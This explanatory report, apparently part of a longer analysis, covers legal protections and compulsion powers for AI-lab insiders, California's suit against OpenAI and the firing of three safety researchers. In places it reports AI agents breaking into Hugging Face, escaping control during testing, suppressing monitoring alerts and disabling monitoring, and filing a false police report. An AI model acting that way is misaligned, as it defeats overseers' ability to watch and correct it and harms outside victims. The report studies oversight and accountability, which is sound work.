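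The bill also leaves out many third-party evaluators. A researcher at METR, for example, is neither employed nor paid by the developer whose model she tests. If she reported that the developer had misrepresented her results, the developer could end her access without violating the bill. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Congress has protected contractors' employees before, and in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley covers the employees of a public company's private contractors.

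The bill provides for double lost pay but does not specify whether pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put Anthropic engineers' median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If a court counted only cash, the doubled award would equal 86 to 112 percent of such an engineer's total lost pay. It would then hardly punish the company, and the engineer might also lose unvested shares that had risen in value. The bill also does not mention that employees on work visas can lose the right to stay in the country if they are dismissed.

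Grassley has presented the bill as a limited measure, saying in remarks his office published that it "isn't about upending any non-disclosure agreements". The bill would prevent an agreement from defeating a whistleblower's claim, but it would not forbid employers to ask new employees to sign a clause that restricts reporting. SB 53 bans such clauses for covered employees, and the SEC's rule bans them for securities matters. Gitau and colleagues want a similar ban in the federal bill.

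Luskin (2025), in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, wanted the bill's definition of a violation to include a company's failure to follow its own safety procedures, such as OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. California has since required large developers to comply with their published frameworks, but the federal bill's definition covers only violations of federal law. An employee who reported that her company had broken its framework would therefore also need to show that it had responded inadequately to a specific danger. Gitau and colleagues propose adding violations of state AI laws to the definition.

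### The attempt to pass the bill

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent before Congress left to campaign, according to Legal 500. This procedure is quick, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties blocking bills this way in the last week before the recess, including one on children's safety online. Grassley's attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on November 5.

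After the Democrats' victories in that month's elections, a Democrat will take over the Senate committee that has held the bill since 2025, and Grassley will lose the chair of his own committee in January. His Democratic co-sponsors could take the lead, but they would have to reintroduce the bill, which expires when the new Congress convenes.

The remaining chance to pass the protections in the old Congress is the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed an amendment to it containing nearly identical whistleblower protections. At the start of December, lawmakers were still trying to add other measures to the final version, especially restrictions on selling AI chips to China.

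### European Union law

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since August 2, 2026, it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Each member state applies the directive through its own laws, so details such as compensation vary.

It protects a wide group, including employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, shareholders, and staff of the developer's contractors and suppliers. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules even if it is not strictly unlawful. They can also report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to.

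This is still formally a law about violations, but it covers many AI dangers because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, keep their models secure and report serious incidents. If the colleague worked in the developer's Dublin office, she could report that the developer was about to release the virus-capable model without adequate safeguards, since the release could itself breach the Act. She would face something like the "failure to respond" problem in the American bill, because a company that manages the risk properly commits no breach. But she could compare the company's response with duties in the AI Act and with the EU's code of practice for such models, whereas the American bill sets no standard.

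The engineer's case is less certain. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so her employer could argue that the Act doesn't cover an agent in an internal test. Under the European Commission's guidelines, however, the duty to manage systemic risk applies throughout a model's life, including development. Her reasonable belief that the Act applied would probably protect her while others settled that question.

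A European employee may report to an authority without telling her employer first. In November 2025 the Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for reports about the AI Act. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. Karl Koch and Abra Ganz, two of the American bill's critics, advised the office on setting it up, according to Gitau and colleagues' analysis.

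The directive also protects some people who go public, which neither SB 53 nor the federal bill does. It applies the same conditions as OpenAI's European policy, which are official inaction, imminent danger, or a risk of retaliation or destroyed evidence. An employee who goes public because an authority has not acted must first give it time to tell her what it has done or plans to do, normally three months and up to six in justified cases. Under the other conditions she does not have to wait.

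A whistleblower who loses her job only has to show that she made a protected report and suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation unless the employer proves that it had a justified reason for dismissing her. She is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach she reported. She may still be prosecuted if she committed a separate crime to get the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

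An engineer in San Francisco can also use the AI Office's tool, but European whistleblower protection may not cover her there. If her employer dismissed her for reporting, she would probably have to sue under American law, and section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local law, not EU law.

### New York, Illinois and Britain

Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the exception among American states because its general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, covers dangers as well as violations. It protects employees, former employees and many individual contractors who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger and cases where the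 employee reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. An employee who reports a danger would have clearer protection in a developer's New York office than in California on a team not covered for such reports.

Like New York, Illinois protects employees who report dangers to the public. Since January 2025, its Whistleblower Act has covered those who tell a government agency or a supervisor about what they believe in good faith is a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. However, few frontier developers do their main work in Illinois, so the act will cover fewer of the people who see such dangers first.

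Since the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, British law has protected workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if no one has broken a law. The worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest. The law covers staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, and it voids any contract term that tries to prevent a protected disclosure.

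The main difficulty in Britain is that no regulator handles AI as a whole, so a worker may not know whom to tell. The law makes it easiest to report to the employer, a lawyer or an official on a government list. Each official covers particular subjects, such as personal data for the information commissioner. A worker may tell others, including journalists, if doing so is reasonable, she is not acting for personal gain, and she meets further conditions, such as having already told her employer. The conditions are looser if the problem she is reporting is exceptionally serious.

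### The engineer's report under three laws

The table applies California, federal and EU law to the undisclosed break-in. It assumes that the engineer reasonably believes the break-in reveals both a catastrophic danger and a breach of her employer's legal duties. It also assumes that Congress has passed the federal bill unchanged and, for the EU column only, that she works in the EU. "Regulator" means California's attorney general in the SB 53 column, a federal agency in the federal column and the AI Office in the EU column.

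| Her job | Whom she tells | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses incident risks for the developer | A regulator | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Maintains the developer's servers | A regulator | Not under SB 53, but section 1102.5 protects a report of a violation | Protected | Protected |
| Independent contractor for the developer | A regulator | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
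| Tests models for an unpaid outside evaluator | A regulator | Not protected | Probably not protected against the developer | Uncertain; depends on her working relationship with the developer |
| Assesses incident risks for the developer | Her manager | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Assesses incident risks for the developer | A member of Congress or of a European parliament | Uncertain | Protected | Uncertain, unless that legislator is a designated recipient |
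| Any of these | The company the agent entered | Not protected | Not protected | No express protection for a private warning |
| Any of these | A journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Protected if she meets the conditions for going public |

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who directly warns the company whose system the agent entered. Her safest course is to tell a regulator and ask it to pass the warning on. Even that may be slow in California, because SB 53's provision on sharing reports lists public bodies as recipients but not private victims.

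### What federal pre-emption could remove

The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the House, would override some state AI rules and set federal safety duties for the largest models. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026. Trahan's office says it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill came from a broader draft that would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models. That ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it, and it would not have affected general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

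Section 1102.5 is a general employment law, so it would have a good chance of surviving. SB 53's whistleblower provisions are harder to classify. They are in the Labor Code, but they apply only to AI developers, so a company could argue that they fall with the rest of the act.

Even if they survived, they would protect less. An employee can report a violation of SB 53 only while SB 53 imposes duties on her employer. Without the duty to follow a published framework, the server engineer who found that the company had broken a promise in its framework would have nothing to report under section 1102.5. That section also covers violations of federal law, so new federal duties could make up for this, but only if they were at least as demanding. Section 1102.5 has no equivalent to the safety researcher's right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. If Congress removed that right without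 passing something like Grassley's bill, she would have no comparable protection in California.

In the autumn Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only less stringent state laws, Lau and colleagues report. Obernolte, who also introduced the House version of the whistleblower bill, had not agreed to the changes by December. The White House has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that an executive order that month told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and look for ways to withhold funds from states that keep them. The order does not repeal any state's law, so California's protections remain in force unless a court or Congress removes them.

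## How courts, regulators and legislatures reach insiders

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who volunteer information, and many insiders never do. A court, regulator or legislature that knows whom to ask can compel an insider to answer. A nondisclosure agreement then matters much less, although the employer still has several ways to influence what the insider says.

### Why an NDA does not excuse a witness

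A witness owes her evidence to the court, which is not a party to her NDA, so she and her employer cannot cancel that duty by agreement. If they could, any company could stop its victims from proving their case by having its staff sign NDAs. In *Grumman Aerospace v. Titanium Metals* (1981), a federal court in New York gave much the same reason for enforcing a subpoena for documents covered by a private confidentiality agreement.

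An insider's employer would also find it hard to sue her over her testimony. Section 47(b) of California's Civil Code shields most statements in judicial and legislative proceedings from civil claims, but not what she tells reporters outside the proceeding.

Many NDAs require employees who receive a subpoena to tell the company. This is reasonable in an ordinary lawsuit, but it can alert the people under investigation when a regulator is keeping its inquiry confidential. In 2016 the SEC fined BlueLinx, a building products distributor, $265,000, partly because its severance agreements required former employees to notify its legal department before disclosing confidential information in response to legal process such as a subpoena.

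An engineer who is willing to talk but worried about her contract can have her lawyer ask the authority to subpoena her. Lawyers call this a friendly subpoena. It makes her disclosure compelled rather than voluntary, but it covers only what the authority asks for, and her employer may eventually find out that she arranged it.

### What still narrows her testimony

In a federal deposition, a lawyer may tell a witness not to answer only to preserve a privilege, to enforce a limit the court has already set, or to ask the judge to stop abusive questioning. Confidentiality is not a valid reason. If a question would reveal a trade secret, the company needs a protective order, preferably before the deposition starts. Without one, its lawyer can object for the record, but the witness still has to answer. Questioning is normally limited to seven hours on a single day.

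The questions also have to be relevant to the case. If the company whose system the agent entered sued her employer, that company's lawyer could ask her about the agent, the monitoring and who had seen the logs, but a judge would probably not allow questions about the design of an unrelated model.

A subpoenaed witness has to answer only the questions she is asked. Suppose a lawyer asks an engineer whether anyone told the board about a break-in. She knows that a colleague told a vice president, who did nothing, but she doesn't know whether anyone told the board. She can truthfully answer "Not that I know of," and the lawyer may never learn about the vice president. An insider who calls a regulator can start with the most important fact instead of waiting for a lawyer to ask about it.

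If the engineer helped set up the test, she might fear that her answers would help prosecutors charge her with a computer crime. The Fifth Amendment lets her refuse a question when a truthful answer could help convict her. She can't refuse merely because the answer would get her fired or incriminate her employer. Prosecutors who want her evidence more than they want to convict her can get a court order granting her immunity. She then has to answer, but they cannot use her testimony, or any evidence it leads them to, in a case against her. A congressional committee can seek a similar order if two-thirds of its members vote for it.

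Congressional committees have long claimed that they may accept or reject the attorney-client privilege as they choose, because it comes from the common law and not the Constitution. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court remarked that recipients of congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep the privilege, but its decision did not depend on that remark. A developer's lawyers would therefore advise an engineer to claim the privilege before a committee, but the committee might order her to answer anyway.

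### The company's lawyers

Company lawyers often speak to an insider before any investigator does. Under the practice that grew out of *Upjohn*, a lawyer who interviews her about an incident should first warn her that he represents the company, not her, and that the company can waive its privilege and disclose what she said without asking her.

In 2006, lawyers for the chipmaker Broadcom interviewed its chief financial officer, William Ruehle, about the backdating of stock options. The same lawyers were also defending him in related lawsuits. Broadcom later had them tell federal investigators what he had said. A trial judge excluded his statements, doubting that the lawyers had warned him properly. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *United States v. Ruehle* (2009) because Ruehle had known that the lawyers were collecting the information for Broadcom's outside auditors and could not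 have expected it to stay confidential.

The warning usually ends with a request to keep the conversation confidential. A lawyer can ask for that to protect the company's privilege, but KBR's mistake was to threaten employees with discipline for discussing anything the interview covered. The American Bar Association's model rules let a company's lawyer ask its employees not to volunteer information to the other side, if the lawyer reasonably believes that keeping quiet will not harm the employees. California's version of the rule omits this permission.

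Before a deposition, the same lawyers may spend days preparing the engineer. They show her documents, practise questions with her and advise her to answer briefly and not to guess. This is lawful as long as they do not help her testify falsely, and it can make her evidence more accurate, since few people remember the sequence of events in a log from six months ago. But after two days of hearing the company's account of the incident, she may come to describe it in the company's words.

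The company may offer an insider joint representation by its own lawyer, or pay for a separate one. Joint representation costs her nothing, but she generally cannot keep secrets from the company if they share a lawyer, so she cannot ask that lawyer in private whether to call the attorney general. A separate lawyer owes his loyalty to her, even if the company pays him. Under professional rules, the company may not interfere with his judgment or learn her confidences without her consent. He may still want to please the company so that it refers other witnesses to him.

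In 2022 Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide, told the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol that her first lawyer, whom allies of Donald Trump were paying, had encouraged her to answer that she did not recall things. The lawyer said that he had represented her honourably and ethically. She gave her best-known testimony after replacing him. An engineer who cannot afford a lawyer may reasonably accept her employer's offer of one, but she should find out who is paying and whether she can choose the lawyer herself.

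### Approaching staff without the company

Lawyers for investigators or opposing parties often cannot contact a company's employees directly. Under rule 4.2 of California's professional conduct rules, once a company has a lawyer for a matter, opposing lawyers need that lawyer's consent to discuss the matter with its directors, officers and managing agents. They also need consent to question an ordinary employee about her own acts if the company could be liable for them. The rule would therefore restrict contact with whoever switched off the test agent's safeguards more than with an engineer who only found the logs afterwards. Government investigators can sometimes use the rule's exception for contacts that the law authorises.

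The no-contact rule restricts lawyers, so it does not prohibit an employee from contacting an authority. The SEC clarified in Rule 21F-17(b) that its staff can talk directly to an employee who has contacted them about a possible securities violation, without first asking the company's lawyer for consent.

In California and most other states, the rule does not cover former employees, although the caller must not ask them to reveal privileged conversations. The usual obstacle is the agreement they signed. *In re JDS Uniphase Corporation Securities Litigation* (2002) involved such agreements. Investors had accused JDS Uniphase, a maker of fibre-optic equipment in California, of misleading them, and wanted to interview people who had worked there. Federal law requires such investors to set out detailed facts in their complaint, but usually postpones discovery until the complaint has survived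 a motion to dismiss. The investors therefore needed former employees to talk before they could subpoena any of them.

The company's confidentiality agreements were broad enough to frighten those people into silence. Judge Claudia Wilken held that the agreements conflicted with public policy insofar as they stopped former employees from helping to investigate wrongdoing that did not involve trade secrets or other confidential business information. A former colleague of the engineer could cite the decision to justify revealing that managers had known about the break-in and told investors nothing. It would help him much less if he wanted to describe how the test environment worked. The decision is also a single trial judge's ruling in a securities case. Other judges need not follow it, and relying on it in a safety dispute would be risky.

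### Who can name an employee

American authorities can direct a demand to the company or to a named person, and the choice affects what they learn. When a party to a federal lawsuit questions the company itself, the company chooses who will speak for it and must prepare that person to give the information reasonably available to it. That representative may never have seen the relevant logs. Authorities can reach an engineer who has seen them only if they know her name, or at least her job.

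| Power | Whom it reaches | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Court subpoena | A named person or the company | Contempt of court, with fines or jail |
| California attorney general's investigative subpoena | A named person or the company | The attorney general asks a court for an order; disobeying the order is contempt |
| Federal Trade Commission's civil investigative demand | A named person or the company | The commission asks a federal court for an order; disobeying the order is contempt |
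| Congressional subpoena | A named person or the company | Prosecution, if the Justice Department agrees, or a lawsuit to enforce the subpoena |
| European Commission's request or evaluation under the AI Act | The company that provides the model | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can both require documents and sworn testimony, and the FTC can also require written answers. Neither can jail a person who refuses, so they must persuade a judge to enforce the demand. The recipient can argue in court that the demand is too broad or burdensome. If it came from the FTC, she can also ask the commission to narrow or cancel it.

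Congress has the most political difficulty enforcing its subpoenas. Contempt of Congress carries between one and twelve months in jail, and two former Trump advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, each served four months in 2024 for defying the House January 6 committee. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to the president. A Democratic committee could not count on it to prosecute the head of an AI company that the White House wanted to help. A statute lets the Senate ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena, and the House can sue after a vote, but either case could take longer than the two years a Congress lasts.

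Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the European Commission demand documents and information from the company that provides a general-purpose model and, in some circumstances, evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse or supply misleading information. Neither article lets it summon a named engineer. An evaluation could show that a model is good at breaking into computers, but not which managers knew this or when. To find that out, the Commission depends on the company's documents and on people who use its own reporting tool.

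### California v. OpenAI

In August 2026, fifteen states demanded that OpenAI explain the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes California's September subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. The state sued in November.

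OpenAI apparently supplied an important fact in California's lawsuit against it. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

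IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure of 80 counts cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta blurred this difference when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Some of the 80 may have been trivial, but outsiders can't tell without the details.

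The complaint alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, the company responded to the state's subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. If that is accurate, the state had received almost nothing that showed what OpenAI's staff had said to each other. A company may have lawful objections to a subpoena, such as privilege, and no judge has yet considered any of OpenAI's.

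NPR reports that the state also accused OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. In a policy published in January, OpenAI tells staff they are free to go to outside authorities. The accusation could still be true if managers discouraged what the policy allowed. To prove it, the state will probably need evidence from employees, including some who stayed silent.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he listed the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying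 agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. In the quoted statements, he did not dispute the figure of 80 or answer the accusation about employees. OpenAI has published more about the July attack than the law required, but it chose what to publish.

The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. It wants the company to change how it tests models, give up profits and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI's two corporate defendants would owe at most $400,000 in total, a trivial amount for either. A court that counted misleading statements to customers separately could impose a far larger penalty.

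No court has ruled on these claims, but the lawsuit changes whom the state can compel to testify. In California's courts, a party can require any current employee of the opposing company to attend a deposition by serving a notice on the company. In federal court, such a notice covers only officers, directors and managing agents, and the party must subpoena anyone else. So if the state learns the name of an engineer who saw the agents escape, it can question her under oath without serving her personally with a subpoena. The state would still have to subpoena former employees, and it would need the help of another state's courts to reach those who have left California.

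Her memory may matter more than usual. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites an OpenAI report from early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this during an incident, the records may have gaps, and the state would have to ask the people who were working that day what happened.

The complaint also quotes a public warning from current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Bonta can use this statement to explain why he sued, but it would do little to prove what happened in a particular test. To prove that, he would need some of its signatories as witnesses.

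California named OpenAI's foundation and its operating company as defendants, along with up to 100 people or entities to be identified later. The Florida Attorney General's Office had already sued the company and Altman personally, accusing them of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings". Florida's case is about harm to children and other users, but the accusation also depends on what insiders told their managers.

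Private groups are attempting something similar. In November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California statute. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cases in which models had acted without human control. One case involved a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the lawsuit reaches discovery, the nonprofits could question staff at all five companies. Unlike the attorney general, they first have to show that they lost money or property because of the alleged conduct.

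### What insiders have added in public

Testimony under oath has already revealed parts of OpenAI's history that the company had not disclosed. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it, and he returned within days. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, later sued the company over its move away from its nonprofit origins. In October 2025 his lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

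The questioning also showed that some of the evidence was weak. Much of the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever acknowledged that he had not checked some of her accounts with the people they concerned. Someone who read only the memo might have taken it for first-hand knowledge. Sutskever also said he thought OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyer, but he was not sure.

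In April 2025 twelve other former employees, including Kokotajlo, Hilton and Saunders, voluntarily asked the court in the same case to accept a brief arguing that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control of the company to recruit and keep staff. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had misled employees about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements. His declaration contradicted Altman's public apology more directly than a signature on a company document could. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, so OpenAI could question his motives.

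Legislators have mostly heard from insiders who volunteered to testify. In September 2024 Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. OpenAI had not disclosed this in its public descriptions of its security. Saunders could speak from experience, but the senators had no internal records to check how long the weaknesses had lasted or who had decided to tolerate them. A subpoena to the company could have obtained those records.

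### The new majorities in Congress

The Democrats' subpoena power begins on January 3, 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that somebody would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. They add that Democrats and outside groups have put AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, the subject the engineer knows about, on the investigation agenda.

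So far lawmakers have mostly talked about executives, though chief executives can truthfully say that they did not read their companies' logs. Barrientos, in *Big Tech CEOs Could Soon Be Forced to Testify Under Oath*, reports that Representative Greg Casar of Texas wants the heads of AI companies to testify under oath. Common Dreams' *Incoming House Oversight Chair Has Two Words for 'Trump Crime Family'* quotes Punchbowl News's prediction that Democrats will want to question Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Robert Garcia, who will chair the House Oversight Committee, said that businesses close to the Trump family would have "no choice but to respond to our questions".

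The National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* warns that if the administration resists demands, committees may turn to companies and private citizens, who risk more by refusing. It lists AI safety among the likely subjects of investigation. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that in November, Representative Delia Ramirez of Illinois and 26 colleagues wrote to 12 technology contractors of the Department of Homeland Security about their data practices and nondisclosure agreements.

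The form of questioning also matters. In late 2026 several House committees arranged to question Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the company's general counsel about advanced chips that had reached China. They chose transcribed interviews, which are private, usually voluntary and often not under oath, although lying in one can still be a crime. Hendrix and Jackson report that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said an interview was critical but "should not replace a public hearing". Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, complained that its chairman had kept the committee out of the interviews.

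Meeks's argument is a good one when the witness is a chief executive, because the public has an interest in hearing the answers. For the engineer, a private session would usually be better. Staff can question her for hours, whereas members at a hearing typically get five minutes each. She can also explain how the agent escaped without revealing the method to the public. If she is afraid of her employer, a committee can compel a deposition instead. In recent Congresses, House rules have let a witness bring her own lawyer to a deposition but excluded lawyers for anyone else, which would keep her employer's lawyer out.

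## Dismissals at AI developers after safety concerns or disclosures

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute at least partly about employees' everyday conversations with outside safety researchers. A congressional committee can keep an employer's lawyer out of a deposition, but no similar protection covers these conversations.

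### The researchers and their outside contacts

All three had worked to keep the reasoning of AI models readable. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can check those steps for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. The Hindustan Times reports that Balesni and Korbak, before joining OpenAI, led a 2025 paper urging developers to preserve this ability, and that Wang was a co-author. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a draft proposal urging the industry to avoid these designs.

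Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's draft in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got OpenAI's authorisation to talk to Greenblatt about it, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Greenblatt was also the Redwood researcher METR brought in to help examine the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report. Korbak says he told colleagues that METR might not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of safety research, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak messaged Greenblatt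 on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI's staff were therefore dealing with the same outsider in a formal investigation and an informal policy debate, and it can't always have been obvious which rules applied to a message.

### The investigation and the dismissals

On September 1 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company also had other reasons to worry about spying that autumn, since the authorities had arrested a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms.

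Security staff called several employees into meetings and asked Wang, Korbak and Balesni to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to read the chats. California generally bars employers from asking to see employees' private messages, but makes an exception for messages that an employer reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation. OpenAI would presumably rely on that exception.

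About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal gives the date as October 1. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* shows that the Wall Street Journal broke the news the same day, with a statement from OpenAI that the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

Each of the three reports being given a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang said OpenAI dismissed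 her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to that inbox for her work. She says that she asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier but it didn't, and that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

On October 8 the fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep its safety researchers in open contact with their peers elsewhere. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues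 afraid to speak.

OpenAI responded the next day with a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", that the company was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once.

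### Agreed, disputed and unpublished

Both sides agree that the researchers had raised safety concerns openly and that OpenAI had tolerated this for some time. The research leaders praised the three for their "willingness to speak up". Nobody denies that staff used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, but the accounts otherwise differ.

| Subject | The researchers | OpenAI | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
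| Contact with METR and Greenblatt | Part of their work, with sensitive details removed | They mishandled sensitive information | Which messages broke which rule |
| Disappearing messages on Signal | Ordinary security practice, according to Korbak | Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason | Whether colleagues who did the same kept their jobs |
| The executive's email | Wang opened a message by mistake and reported it | No objection to the access itself | What OpenAI thinks she did wrong |
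| The leak to The Information | They deny it, and so does Greenblatt | It opened an investigation after the article | Whether it found the source |
| The reason for the dismissals | Their safety work and outside contacts | Breaches of policy and trust | The investigation's findings |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. He also conceded that the company's description could fit anything from a pretext to misconduct that no employer could ignore. The lack of detail from OpenAI doesn't settle the matter, because a company would want to keep a weak reason private, but also a strong one that involved a secret model design or another employee's correspondence.

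None of the three appears to have announced a lawsuit, a settlement or a complaint to an agency. Agency complaints can be confidential, so any of them may have filed one without outsiders knowing.

### The House Democrats' letter

Representative Greg Casar had been writing to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack since August. OpenAI replied on August 31, and in a follow-up letter Casar called its "unwillingness" to provide the information deeply concerning. On October 29 he and nineteen other House Democrats wrote again, this time also about the dismissals. They asked eleven groups of questions and requested answers by November 13, according to Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*.

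The lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

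Answers to these questions would fill most of the last column in the table, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. It has been slow with such requests before. Senator Grassley's staff asked for its past and current employment agreements in the summer of 2024, and by August a spokesperson for the senator said the staff had still not received the agreements, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024).

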